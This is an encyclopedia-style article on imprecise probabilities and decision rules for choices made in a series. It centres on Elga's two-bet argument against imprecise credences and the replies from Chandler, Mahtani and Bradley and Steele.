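# Imprecise credences and sequential decisions in forecasts of catastrophic risk

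## Beliefs given as sets of probabilities, and rules for choosing with them

Imprecise probability is a family of models of belief used in philosophy, statistics, economics and engineering. In these models, a person's degree of belief in a claim can be a set or range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. Orthodox Bayesians hold instead that a rational person has a single exact probability for every claim they have an opinion about, revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and uses it to weigh their options. Philosophers call this single probability a sharp credence.

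Imprecise credences suit forecasts of catastrophe because there is no long run of past cases to count. One example in the literature is a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Another, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), is global warming of more than four degrees by 2080, where it is hard to see why 0.75 would be the right credence and 0.75001 the wrong one. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can act sensibly on a range of probabilities. Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no acceptable rule leads from ranges to choices when the choices come in a series. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied in 2014 that some of the rules he rejected are legitimate.

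### Why thin evidence might call for a range

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the example that frames the dispute. A stranger on the street pulls a regular-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object will be toothpaste? The onlooker has no relevant statistics, and no symmetry among the possibilities suggests an even split, so any precise figure, such as 18%, 54% or 91%, seems arbitrary. One might answer with a range instead, say from 10% to 80%, and add that no single number inside it is the onlooker's real credence.

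The bag produces this effect because what little evidence there is does not support any particular probability. Scarcity of evidence alone is not enough. Hardly anyone has evidence on whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet 50% is plainly about right.

James Joyce, Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, all of whom Elga quotes before arguing against them, think that evidence like this justifies the spread. For Joyce, imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Levi thinks that a definite number can be arbitrary on the evidence available, and Walley regards lack of information as the most important source of imprecision. None of them is making a point about the limits of human brains. Give the onlooker every computer and brain upgrade one likes, as Elga puts the view, but no new evidence about the bag, and an exact credence still looks unwarranted. So the two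 camps disagree about what an ideal reasoner would be like. On the orthodox view, only a shortage of computing power and self-knowledge keeps people from having exact probabilities. On the rival view, someone with no such shortage could still lack them, because the evidence is poor. (Miriam Schoenfield takes a position in between: the evidence always supports some exact credence, but people with limited capacities need not have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry grants her only that complexity is sometimes the source of imprecision.)

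Joyce also argues from the difference between the weight of evidence, meaning how much there is, and its balance, meaning which side it favors. For example, one coin may be known to be fair and have landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while another has an unknown bias and has never been tossed. An orthodox Bayesian will most likely have a credence of 0.5 in heads for both. Someone who uses ranges can keep 0.5 for the first coin and use the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second, which seems to reflect a real difference between the two cases.

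Defenders of the orthodox view can reasonably reply that the two credences of 0.5 differ in how far new evidence would move them. Someone who starts out treating every possible bias of the untossed coin as equally likely goes from 1/2 to 2/3 on seeing a single head, while one more head would barely change their credence for the coin with a long record. So a sharp credence, together with facts about how it would change, can capture the weight of evidence. But it cannot justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin, at least for someone who maximises expected winnings. Many people have that preference, and part of the dispute is whether it deserves a justification.

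The width of a range does not reliably show how much evidence supports it. If one witness reports that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness reports that it favours tails, we have more evidence than if there were no witnesses, but the range may stay wide. The boundaries of a range may also be as arbitrary as the exact numbers people wanted to avoid, since there seems to be no reason to choose 10% to 80% over 11% to 79%. Elga mentions Scott Sturgeon's suggestion that the boundaries should themselves be vague.

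Even if no number is uniquely right, it doesn't follow that no number is right, so this is a bad argument for ranges. Elga allows that one perfectly rational person could have a credence of 18% in toothpaste and another could have 54% on the same evidence. But he denies that a perfectly rational person could have no exact credence.

### Representors and how they change

In some cases the end points of a range are not arbitrary in the least. Suppose that a dam will fail if, and only if, a heavy flood comes and the spillway gate jams. The engineers have good grounds for a probability of 60% for each event and no idea how the two are related. If the gate jams in exactly those cases where the flood comes, the probability of both is 60%. If the two coincide as rarely as possible, it is 20%, because two events with a probability of 0.6 each must overlap by at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. In general,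 for any claims X and Y,

max(0, p(X) + p(Y) − 1) ≤ p(X and Y) ≤ min(p(X), p(Y)).

The engineers' evidence therefore supports no range narrower than 20% to 60% for the probability of failure. They could get a single number, 36%, by assuming that flood and jam are independent, but they have no evidence for that assumption.

The standard formal model of such a state is a set of probability functions that together represent the agent's whole state of belief. Bas van Fraassen called this set the agent's representor. Each function assigns a number to every claim in some field consistently, so that the numbers for a claim and its denial always sum to 1. A common picture of the set is a committee whose members each have exact opinions about everything. The agent holds any opinion that all the members share and has no settled view where they differ.

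A representor contains more information than the probability ranges derived from it, and the difference matters for betting. Suppose one ticket pays 100 if the dam fails and another pays 100 if it holds. On the engineers' range, the first ticket is worth between 20 and 60, and the second between 40 and 80. Together the tickets pay 100 whatever happens, so every function in the representor gives the pair an expected value of exactly 100. Adding the ends of the two ranges loses this information and gives a range of 60 to 140.

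Averaging the committee's probabilities also loses information. Suppose two members both regard X and Y as independent, but one gives each claim a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The average of their probability functions gives 1/2 to each claim and 5/18 to both together. Independence would require 1/4, so X and Y are not independent under the average, although both members believe they are.

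An orthodox Bayesian who learns E changes their credence in X to p(X and E) / p(E), which is called conditioning. Generalised conditioning updates a representor by discarding any function that gave E a probability of zero and conditioning each of the others on E. Suppose an inspector finds seepage at the dam, and every function put the chance of this finding at 80% if the dam is going to fail and 20% if it is not. The function that gave failure a probability of 20% now gives it 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), which is 50%. The function that gave it 60% now gives it 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 86%. The range has shifted from 20–60% to about 50–86%.

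Sometimes a range widens whichever way the evidence turns out, an effect called dilation. A range from 0 to 1 does not respond at all to evidence like the inspector's. A function that starts at 0 stays at 0, a function that starts at 1 stays at 1, and each value in between has a starting point that leads to it, so the range after the finding is again 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley was not much troubled by it, since he thought total ignorance a rather trivial state, and ranges that merely come close to it do allow learning. For example, a function that starts at 1% climbs above 99.9% after ten independent findings like the one at the dam. Susanna Rinard concludes that the range from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. Examples often use this range because it makes the arithmetic easy, but it is a poor model of a real forecaster.

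### Four rules for a single choice

For an agent with a sharp credence, the theory of choice is short. The expected utility of an option is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and a rational agent takes an option whose expected utility is highest. In Elga's illustration, a bet wins 50 if it rains and loses 4 if it does not, and the agent's credence in rain is 20%. The expected gain is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = 6.8. Turning the bet down yields 0, so the agent accepts. (Elga assumes, to keep the sums simple, that each further unit of money is worth as much to the agent as the last. The same assumption holds in what follows.)

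With a representor, an option has a set of expected utilities, one for each probability function, and expected utility theory no longer settles what to do. Elga thinks that anyone who defends imprecise credences must explain how they constrain choice, and there are many candidate rules.

Suppose a ticket costs 30 and pays 100 if the dam fails, and the buyer's credence in failure runs from 20% to 60%, as it did before the inspection. If the probability of failure is p, the expected gain from buying is 100p − 30. This is −10 at 20%, 0 at 30% and +30 at 60%. The expected gain from refusing is 0 at every probability in the range.

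Under gamma-maximin, the cautious rule, an agent chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the representor is highest. That minimum is −10 for buying and 0 for refusing, so the agent refuses.

Under the midpoint rule, the agent bets as if their probability were the middle of the range. Here the midpoint is 40%, which gives the ticket an expected gain of 10, so the agent buys it.

Under the non-dominated-set rule, which Walley calls maximality, an option is permissible unless some other option has higher expected utility under every probability function in the representor. Buying has higher expected utility than refusing at 50% and lower at 25%, so the agent may do either.

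E-admissibility, Levi's rule, asks more of an option: it is permissible only if it is best under at least one function in the representor. Buying is best at 50% and refusing is best at 25%, so again the agent may do either. (Levi adds further tests to choose among the options that pass.)

All four rules require the agent to buy at prices below 20 and to refuse at prices above 60. Between those prices, the midpoint rule requires buying below 40 and refusing above it, the two permissive rules allow either choice, and gamma-maximin requires refusing. A gamma-maximin agent also will not issue the ticket to somebody else for less than 60, because the lowest expected gain from doing so would be negative. Defenders of ranges want this gap between buying and selling prices. They say that suspending judgement should include a willingness to stay out of a bet altogether, and that a sharp agent always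 finds at least one side of any bet acceptable.

When the permissive rules leave a choice open, the agent is not indifferent in the ordinary sense. Someone indifferent between buying and refusing at 30 would buy at 29. But with the range from 20% to 60%, the expected gain at 29 is between −9 and +31, so both options remain permissible. Seamus Bradley accepts this kind of result in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*. He is concerned with climate policy, where engineers must design flood defences before anyone knows how floods will be distributed, and he suggests that when uncertainty is that severe, rationality may only rule out some options.

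The ticket example cannot distinguish the two permissive rules, because they always agree when there are only two options. If refusing does not beat buying under every function, then buying is at least as good as refusing under some function, and so is a best option under that function.

These rules can give different verdicts once a third option is added. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer an agent a bet that pays 1 if some claim H is true, a bet that pays 1 if H is false, or a sure 0.4. They use a credence in H from 0.25 to 0.75, but the verdicts are the same with the full range from 0 to 1. If the probability of H is p, the bets have expected utilities of p and 1 − p. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the sure 0.4 is never best and E-admissibility excludes it. But neither bet is better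 than the sure 0.4 at every p. The bet on H is better only where p is above 0.4, and the bet against H only where p is below 0.6. The non-dominated-set rule therefore permits all three options. Gamma-maximin selects the sure 0.4, since each bet's lowest expected utility over the full range is 0. The midpoint rule excludes the sure 0.4, as E-admissibility does.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, finds the same pattern with a narrower range. He compares six options on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. The non-dominated-set rule leaves four of them and E-admissibility leaves three. Gamma-maximin picks only one, a guaranteed payment of 2.35, which is not E-admissible. He also proves that every option that is E-admissible or selected by gamma-maximin is non-dominated.

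The non-dominated-set rule can permit an option that is not best under any probability function in the representor. Troffaes leans towards seeing this as a fault, because a random mixture of other options can beat such an option. In the case with the sure 0.4, the agent can toss a fair coin and take the bet on H if it lands heads and the bet against H if it lands tails. The expected utility is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. That beats 0.4 under every function, so if the agent may randomise, the non-dominated-set rule excludes the sure 0.4, as E-admissibility does. Walley proved that the two rules always agree when randomising is allowed, provided that the representor contains every mixture of its members and includes its own boundary. Schervish and colleagues give a case where the representor lacks part of its boundary and the rules disagree even with randomising.

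The argument from randomising works only for the expected utility before the coin lands. Afterwards, the agent holds one of the two bets, whose expected utility could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the comparison with a sure payment is unsettled again.

### Choices in a series

Cases like that need a decision tree, which lays out a series of choices as branching paths. The agent picks the branch at some forks, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in a payoff. A plan specifies which branch the agent will take at every fork where they choose, whatever the earlier chance outcomes.

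Suppose a gamma-maximin agent with a credence in H from 0 to 1 must either take a sure 0.4 now or toss the coin for one of the two bets. After the toss, the agent may keep the bet or trade it for a sure 0.3. At the start, the best plan is to toss and keep the bet, which has an expected utility of 0.5 under every probability function in the set. (Tossing and then trading gives 0.3, and a plan to keep one bet but trade the other has a lowest expected utility of 0.15.) But if the toss gives the agent the bet on H, for example, the lowest expected utility of keeping it is 0, so trading is now better by gamma-maximin. This is called dynamic inconsistency, which means choosing at a later step against the plan one judged best at the start, though nothing unforeseen has happened.

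How the agent responds depends on how they approach the decision tree. A myopic chooser picks whatever looks best at each step, without predicting later steps. Tossing looks best at the start and trading looks best after the toss, so they toss, then trade, and end with 0.3 when they could have had 0.4.

A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the end of the tree, predicting their later choices and treating them as fixed. Since they foresee the trade, tossing is worth only 0.3 to them, and they take the sure 0.4. This avoids the worst outcome but gives up a plan they rate more highly.

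A resolute chooser adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out even where they would later choose otherwise, so they toss the coin and keep the bet. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defend resolute choice by arguing that people who keep to their plans sometimes do better, by their own standards, than people who do not. Michael Bratman objects that this amounts to a kind of rule-worship. If the agent would rather trade once the coin has landed, it is unclear why an earlier plan should count against trading.

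An agent with a sharp credence who updates by conditioning does not face this problem, because a plan with the highest expected utility at the start still has it at every later step the agent might reach. Unlike gamma-maximin, the two permissive rules do not require the agent to trade the bet after the toss. But they permit both keeping it and trading it, so an agent who applies either rule one step at a time may pass up 0.4, toss the coin, and end up with 0.3.

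## Elga's two bets

An agent who applies a permissive rule one step at a time can lose out in a much simpler series than the one with the coin toss. Elga's example uses only two bets on a single claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

- Bet A: lose 10 if H is true, win 15 otherwise.
- Bet B: win 15 if H is true, lose 10 otherwise.

A bookmaker offers the agent Bet A and, as soon as the agent has accepted or declined it, Bet B. An agent who takes both wins 15 on one and loses 10 on the other, so they gain 5 whether or not it rains.

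Taking Bet A is equivalent to selling, for 15, a ticket that pays 25 if H is true. Taking Bet B is equivalent to buying the same ticket for 10. An agent who would buy the ticket only for less than 10 and sell it only for more than 15 will refuse both trades and miss a sure gain of 5.

The details of the case rule out the innocent reasons for refusing both bets. The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming. They learn nothing relevant, forget nothing, and do not reinterpret their evidence, so their opinion about H stays the same throughout. They care only about money, and each further unit is worth as much to them as the last. They also regard H as independent of their betting. A bet on tomorrow's weather normally meets this last condition, but a baseball player's bet on a series he is about to play in may not, because he may think his choice has some bearing on who wins.

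Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, traces earlier versions of the problem to Peter Hammond and Teddy Seidenfeld, who, unlike Elga, did not think it decisive against imprecise credences.

### The arithmetic

If the probability of H is p, the expected gains are

Bet A: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p

Bet B: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10.

Bet A is therefore worth taking when p is below 60%, and Bet B when p is above 40%.

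| Probability of H | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B | Expected gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | −7.5 | 5 |
| 40% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 60% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | −5 | 10 | 5 |

Every probability is below 60% or above 40%, so refusing both bets is never the best plan for an agent with a sharp credence, who will always take at least one. The agent need not take both. Someone who is 80% confident of rain does better with Bet B alone, which has an expected gain of 10, than with the pair.

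Now suppose the agent's credence in H runs from 10% to 80%. The expected gain runs from −5 to 12.5 for Bet A and from −7.5 to 10 for Bet B, so each bet looks favorable at one end of the credence range and unfavorable at the other.

A narrower range makes the problem smaller but does not remove it. Elga points out that some pair of bets will create the same problem for any imprecise credence. With a range from 30% to 32%, for example, the agent could be offered 31.5 for a ticket that pays 100 if the event occurs, and then be offered an identical ticket at a price of 30.5. Each trade has an expected gain of between −0.5 and 1.5, and the two together guarantee a gain of 1.

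### Is it irrational to refuse both?

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this situation will take at least one of the bets. He asks the reader to imagine someone who cares only about money, knows that both bets will be offered, and rejects both, and to agree that this person is not perfectly rational. He says he has "no additional arguments" for anyone who disagrees.

The premise that it is irrational to refuse both bets needs more support than the principle that it is irrational to choose an option when another available one is certain to be better. Nearly everyone accepts that principle, and refusing both bets does leave the agent worse off than taking both, whether or not H is true. But as Chandler explains in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, the agent never chooses between both bets and neither. They choose whether to take Bet A, with the decision about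 Bet B still to come, and later they choose whether to take Bet B. Neither bet is certain to be better than refusing it. The premise is therefore a further requirement, that choices made at different times should fit together, and it needs its own argument.

Some philosophers think that it needs none. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, agrees with Elga that refusing both bets would be irrational. She doesn't mean this in a technical sense, just that it would be a stupid thing to do and that her reader wouldn't do it. But Levi knew that his own theory permitted such refusals, and accepted this. He thought that forbidding them would make people's judgements of probability too rigid over time.

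Levi's view is more attractive when the two choices are further apart. Lennertz repeats an example from Sarah Moss, in which your elderly mother must move in either with you or with your sister in a distant city, and it is very hard to judge where she would be happier. You decide she will probably be happier with you. A friend offers you 5,000 frequent flyer miles for five bus tickets, and you decline because your mother would use the bus. The next morning, with no new evidence, you have second thoughts and expect her to live with your sister. Another friend offers you six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and you decline because you will need the miles to visit. If you had accepted both offers, you would have the same number of miles and one more bus ticket. Moss thinks you did nothing irrational, even if you knew all along that both offers were coming.

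Mahtani finds this persuasive but does not think it helps someone who refuses Elga's bets. The bets come in quick succession, on a question hardly worth agonising over, so the agent has not really changed their mind. That seems right, but it also means that the premise is most convincing for bets offered seconds apart and would need more defence as a rule for decisions separated by months of deliberation.

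### Rules that are too permissive or too strict

Elga grants the premise and asks what rule could connect a range of probabilities to choices without violating it.

The non-dominated-set rule and E-admissibility both fail because they allow an agent to refuse both bets. The agent may refuse Bet A because its expected gain is −5 if the probability of H is 80%, and may then refuse Bet B because its expected gain is −7.5 if that probability is 10%. An agent who was 80% confident of H would want Bet B, and one who was 10% confident would want Bet A. No single probability in the range supports both refusals, but neither rule requires the agent to use the same probability for both choices.

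Chandler objects that this calculation ignores Bet B, which the agent knows is coming. He is right that the value of Bet A should depend on what the agent expects to do next. But he also finds that looking ahead does not solve the problem for permissive rules. These rules allow the agent to take or refuse Bet B whatever they did about Bet A, so the agent cannot predict their later choice from the rule. If they think they are equally likely to take Bet B whether or not they hold Bet A, then Bet B adds the same amount to the value of taking Bet A as to the value of refusing it. At 80%, taking Bet A is therefore still worse than refusing it by 5, and the agent may refuse Bet A and later Bet B as well.

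Strict rules avoid this by making the agent bet as if they had an exact probability. Under the midpoint rule, an agent with a range from 10% to 80% bets as if the probability of H were 45%. Bet A's expected gain is then 3.75 and Bet B's is 1.25, so the agent takes both.

Elga objects that strict rules defeat the purpose of having a range. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if the next object out of the stranger's bag is toothpaste. Under the midpoint rule, the agent must value the ticket at exactly 45. If the evidence is too poor to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of exactly 45.

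Under the midpoint rule, the width of the range has no effect on what anyone does. An agent with a range from 44% to 46% would value the ticket at 45 too. The rule also cannot justify preferring to bet on a familiar coin over an untossed one, because the middle of a range from 0 to 1 is 0.5, the same as the probability for the familiar coin. A defender of the rule could say that people need exact prices in order to act, whatever they believe.

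### Narrow, Plan and Sequence

Elga thinks that a defender of ranges needs a rule that forbids refusing both bets but leaves the agent free to refuse Bet B when it is the only bet on offer. He can think of three proposals that fit, which he calls Narrow, Plan and Sequence.

Under Narrow, an agent who acts drops from their representor every probability function under which the act was not permissible. Refusing Bet A is permissible only if the probability of H is at least 60%, so an agent who refuses it goes from a range of 10% to 80% to a range of 60% to 80%. The expected gain from Bet B is then between 5 and 10, so the agent has to take it. An agent who was never offered Bet A still has the wide range and may refuse Bet B.

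Elga rejects Narrow because it changes people's opinions when their evidence has not changed. Suppose someone's credence in rain today is so imprecise that they may wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that is not waterproof. Under Narrow, putting on the poncho makes them confident that it will rain, and putting on the jacket makes them confident that it won't. Yet they have learned only what they are wearing. They know that their clothes do not affect the weather, and that an urge to put on a poncho does not mean they have sensed rain.

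Mahtani gives a related example. An agent with a wide range buys, on a whim, a ticket for 0.51 that pays 1 if a certain claim is true. The wind then blows away the betting slips, so the bookmaker cancels every bet. Five minutes later he offers the agent the same kind of ticket for 0.50. Under Narrow, the agent must buy it, because buying at 0.51 removed every probability below 51% from their representor. It seems more natural to say that they may choose again. Together, the two examples make Narrow very hard to defend.

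Plan does not change the agent's beliefs. Whenever an agent with an imprecise credence acts, they also plan later choices that fit with that action, and they carry out the plan unless something unforeseen happens. So an agent who refuses Bet A plans to take Bet B and then takes it.

Elga's objection involves Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence in rain. Suppose she has refused Bet A and is now considering Bet B. If she takes it, she will end up 15 ahead if it rains and 10 behind if it doesn't. If she refuses it, she will neither gain nor lose anything. Now suppose she was never offered Bet A and is considering only Bet B. Her options have the same monetary consequences, and her beliefs about the rain are the same. Elga concludes that rationality must require the same thing of her in both situations. But under Plan, Sally may refuse Bet B if it is offered alone,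 and must take it if she has already refused Bet A.

The obvious reply is that refusing Bet B would break Sally's plan in one situation and not in the other. Elga asks whether Sally minds breaking her plans. If breaking them makes her feel guilty, for example, she cares about something other than money, which Elga's example rules out. If she doesn't mind, it is mysterious why a plan should count against doing what she would otherwise be free to do. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors.

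This is the same dispute as the one about resolute choice. Elga sides with Bratman against McClennen and Gauthier, and says in a footnote that he cannot do justice to that literature. So he has not refuted Plan for anyone who finds resolute choice reasonable, because they will say that Sally's earlier decision matters even though it does not change what she can still gain or lose.

Under Sequence, which Elga adapts from a proposal by Caspar Hare and Brian Weatherson, a series of acts can be irrational even if each act in it is rational. Sally's refusals of Bet A and Bet B are each permissible, but the combination is not. Refusing Bet B is a permissible act whether or not she had the chance to take Bet A. But if a perfectly rational agent must also avoid irrational series, a Sally who has refused Bet A must take Bet B to stay perfectly rational, while a Sally considering Bet B alone could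 refuse it. Elga therefore rejects Sequence for the same reason as Plan.

Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, tries to keep Elga's premise and also treat Sally alike in both situations. He thinks an imprecise credence is vague in the way the word "tall" is. Sally should do whatever maximises expected utility given her credence, but her credence is indeterminate. If it is above 60%, she was right to refuse Bet A and would be wrong to refuse Bet B. If it is below 40%, the reverse is true. If it is in between, both refusals are wrong. So if she refuses both, she has definitely made a mistake, although it may be indeterminate which refusal was wrong. Whether she should take Bet B is equally indeterminate in both situations, so her history makes no difference to it.

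Roberts's view fits Elga's judgements about the case surprisingly well, but it does not help Sally much. She has to decide about Bet B, and on this view it is indeterminate what she should do. Roberts acknowledges and accepts this drawback.

### The errata of 2012

Elga wrongly included gamma-maximin in his list of rejected rules. In a footnote to his 2010 paper, he claimed that it can permit an agent to refuse both bets in turn. He withdraws the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), and says he should have seen the mistake long before because Seidenfeld had pressed closely related points in an extended email correspondence. He credits Sahlin and Weirich, who defend gamma-maximin against his argument in *Unsharp sharpness*, with discovering the mistake independently.

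The footnote would have been right about a myopic agent, who considers each bet by itself. Such an agent, if it uses gamma-maximin, refuses both bets because the lowest expected gain is −5 for Bet A and −7.5 for Bet B, while refusing either bet yields 0.

A sophisticated chooser starts from the second decision and works backwards. If they already hold Bet A, taking Bet B as well gives them a sure 5, while refusing it leaves them with Bet A alone, which has a lowest expected gain of −5. They will therefore take Bet B. If they have refused Bet A, taking Bet B has a lowest expected gain of −7.5 and refusing it gives 0, so they will refuse it. When the bookmaker offers Bet A, the chooser can therefore foresee that taking it will lead to a sure 5 and refusing it will lead to 0. They take Bet A, and then Bet B.

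This works because Bet A has its lowest expected gain at 80% and Bet B has its lowest at 10%, and no function in the representor gives H both probabilities. The two lowest expected gains add up to −12.5, but the pair has an expected gain of 5 under every function. In general, the lowest expected gain of two bets together is never lower than the sum of their separate lowest expected gains, and it is higher when each bet does well where the other does badly. For example, a fire insurance policy is a poor gamble for someone who owns nothing, but it reduces a homeowner's financial risk.

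The Sally argument does not undermine this solution. If Sally uses gamma-maximin, she refuses Bet B both after refusing Bet A and when Bet B is offered alone, so she does the same thing in both of Elga's situations. She takes Bet B only when she already holds Bet A. As Mahtani points out, her choice is then different, because taking Bet B removes her exposure to a loss instead of creating it.

The agent is not dynamically inconsistent here, unlike in the coin-toss case. The plan of taking both bets has the highest minimum at the start, and the agent still wants to follow it when Bet B arrives because they learn nothing relevant between the two choices.

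Chandler proves that a gamma-maximin agent takes at least one of the bets, whatever their range for H. If the bottom of the range is above 40%, Bet B has a positive expected gain at every probability in the range, so an agent who has refused Bet A will take Bet B. If the bottom is at 40% or lower, the lowest expected gain from refusing Bet A is at most 0, while the lowest from taking it is at least 5, because the agent can then add Bet B. The agent therefore takes Bet A.

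His proof needs some conditions that Elga did not state. The agent must be certain that they will choose rationally when Bet B comes, know their own representor, be sure that their opinion about H will not change, and remember what they did about Bet A. An agent without this self-knowledge might use gamma-maximin and still refuse both bets. But Chandler says that Elga has given no reason to hold such an agent to the premise, and it would be odd to do so, since the reason to expect a rational person to take one of the bets is that they can foresee the results of their choices.

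Other rules that determine the agent's choices can work in the same way. One of Mahtani's examples is maximax, the opposite of gamma-maximin, which selects the option with the greatest highest expected utility. An agent who holds Bet A would then keep it alone, since its highest expected gain is 12.5, and an agent who has refused Bet A would take Bet B, whose highest is 10. Since 12.5 is greater than 10, the agent takes only Bet A, which is enough to satisfy the premise.

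The errata also correct Elga's claim that the midpoint rule requires agents to bet just as if they had exact probabilities. Moss found a case in which an agent who follows the rule bets in a way that no rational agent with exact probabilities would.

Suppose that exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and that the representor contains three functions. Each function gives a different candidate a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each. The range for every candidate is then 10% to 80%, with a midpoint of 45%. For each candidate there is a ticket that pays 100 if that candidate wins, and the agent values each ticket at 45. If they price the tickets separately, they will pay 44 for each, spend 132, and collect exactly 100. No consistent set of exact probabilities could give all three candidates 45%, because the total would be 135%.

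Elga concludes that the midpoint rule is even worse than he had claimed. This correction strengthens his case against ranges, while the correction about gamma-maximin weakens it.

### How much of the argument is left

Elga set out to show that no rule for making choices with imprecise credences is acceptable. His argument no longer shows this, because gamma-maximin satisfies his main premise. In the errata, he replies that the rule has other problems, in particular that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. This may be a good reason to reject gamma-maximin, but it has nothing to do with the two bets. To restore his original conclusion, he would need a separate objection to every rule that satisfies the premise.

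If we accept the premise, the argument still works against the two permissive rules when an agent applies them one choice at a time. Bradley and Steele defend rules of this kind in their reply to Elga. The argument also works against the midpoint rule, and Narrow is no less vulnerable than before. Plan and Sequence are vulnerable only if Sally's past choices should not affect what she ought to do now.

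Elga could also apply his complaint about strict rules to gamma-maximin. With a range from 10% to 80%, an agent who follows this rule will pay at most 10 for a ticket that pays 100 if H is true, and will sell one for no less than 80. If it was strange for poor evidence to fix one exact price, it may be just as strange for it to fix two. However, the gap between these prices depends on the width of the range, so a gamma-maximin agent, unlike one who uses the midpoint rule, behaves differently when the evidence is worse.

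Mahtani develops a stronger objection along these lines. She thinks people with imprecise credences typically behave unstably. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains in London at midday on New Year's Day several years from now. You would gladly buy it for 0.01 and refuse it at 0.99. At 0.45 you might waver, and whatever you decided, you could easily have decided the opposite with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani compares this to guessing whether a large jar holds at least 150 sweets. If the ticket instead paid 1 when a fair coin landed heads, you would waver only at a price of exactly 0.50.

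If she is right, the gamma-maximin solution is incomplete. The agent has to predict what they will do about Bet B before they decide about Bet A. But after refusing Bet A, taking Bet B is like buying a ticket that pays 1 at a price of 0.40, and that price is well inside a range from 10% to 80%. An agent who wavers over such tickets cannot predict their own choice, so they cannot work backwards from it.

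This objection seems stronger against gamma-maximin as a description of people than as an ideal. Mahtani allows that someone might adopt a fixed policy for choices that their evidence does not settle. A perfectly rational agent who always followed gamma-maximin, and knew it, could predict their response to Bet B, and Elga's question was about perfectly rational agents. But the objection shows that gamma-maximin leaves out the wavering that makes ranges seem realistic. For this reason Mahtani thinks that Plan and Sequence are the serious contenders. A defender of either could say that people may waver over most bets but must make their choices fit together in special cases such as Elga's. They would still have to answer the Sally argument.

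Requiring sharp credences also does not easily explain why it is irrational to refuse both bets. Mahtani asks whether having a sharp credence guarantees stable betting. If it does not, a person with a sharp credence might waver and refuse both bets. If it does, the requirement implies that almost everyone is irrational, because almost everyone wavers over some bets. Elga could reply that people merely fall short of a demanding ideal. But Mahtani thinks refusing both bets is foolish in the ordinary sense, and most people who waver over a bet on distant weather would still have the sense to accept both bets and gain a sure 5.

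## Bradley and Steele's reply to Elga

Mahtani thinks that refusing both bets is plainly foolish, and asks which rule could explain why. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, question the principle that would make it irrational. They argue that someone with imprecise credences can make a reasonable series of decisions, which they take to be what matters. In their view, Elga concludes otherwise only because he implicitly relies on principles of rationality that are too strong.

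Bradley and Steele make two objections. The first is to what they call Retrospective Rationality, the demand that a completed series of choices should never be worse than another series the agent could have made. The second is to the idea that Bet B should look the same to an agent whether or not she has already taken Bet A. The second objection helps gamma-maximin but not the permissive rules, so anyone who defends the permissive rules needs the first.

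### One choice among four plans, or two choices in a row

Suppose Sally cares only about money and her credence in rain runs from 10% to 80%. If she had to decide on both bets at once, she would choose among four plans, whose expected gains depend on the probability of rain, p.

| Plan | Expected gain | Over Sally's range | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both | 5 | 5 | between 40% and 60% |
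| Take only Bet A | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 | below 40% |
| Take only Bet B | 25p − 10 | −7.5 to 10 | above 60% |
| Take neither | 0 | 0 | never |

The non-dominated-set rule excludes taking neither bet, because taking both has a higher expected gain under every function in her representor. It permits the other three plans, and so does E-admissibility, because each has the highest expected gain under some function in her representor.

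Even interval dominance, a much weaker rule that Chandler includes in his comparison, correctly excludes taking neither bet. It excludes an option only if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some other option, and taking neither bet has a highest expected gain of 0, which is below the sure gain of 5. The rule is so weak that it can permit an option that is certain to be worse than another. For example, if one option pays 2 or 4 depending on the weather and another pays 1 or 3 in the same two cases, someone whose credence ranges from 0 to 1 may choose the second, because its highest expected utility of 3 is above the first option's lowest of 2.

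The problem arises when Sally makes the two decisions one after the other. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, follows his paper with Steele and draws both versions as decision trees. The first tree has a single fork with four branches, and the second has a fork for Bet A followed by a fork for Bet B. In the second tree, the non-dominated-set rule permits Sally to refuse each bet in turn, even though refusing both is the one plan it forbids in the first.

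### Is it a defence that the sure 5 has gone?

Elga treats the verdict on the whole plan as the standard and faults the step-by-step choices for failing to meet it. Bradley and Steele think this is the wrong way round. They complain that Retrospective Rationality is no use to someone deciding what to do, who should be trying to make the best decision she can at the time. Once Sally has refused Bet A, she can no longer get the sure 5. She can either gamble on rain or keep what she has, and neither is certain to turn out better.

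Bradley and Steele are right that the demand is too strong if it has no exceptions. Suppose the bookmaker offers Bet A without mentioning Bet B. Sally refuses it, he then offers Bet B, and she refuses that too. She ends up 5 worse off, whatever the weather, than if she had accepted both bets. But when she refused Bet A, she had no way of knowing that he would offer Bet B, so it would be harsh to call her irrational.

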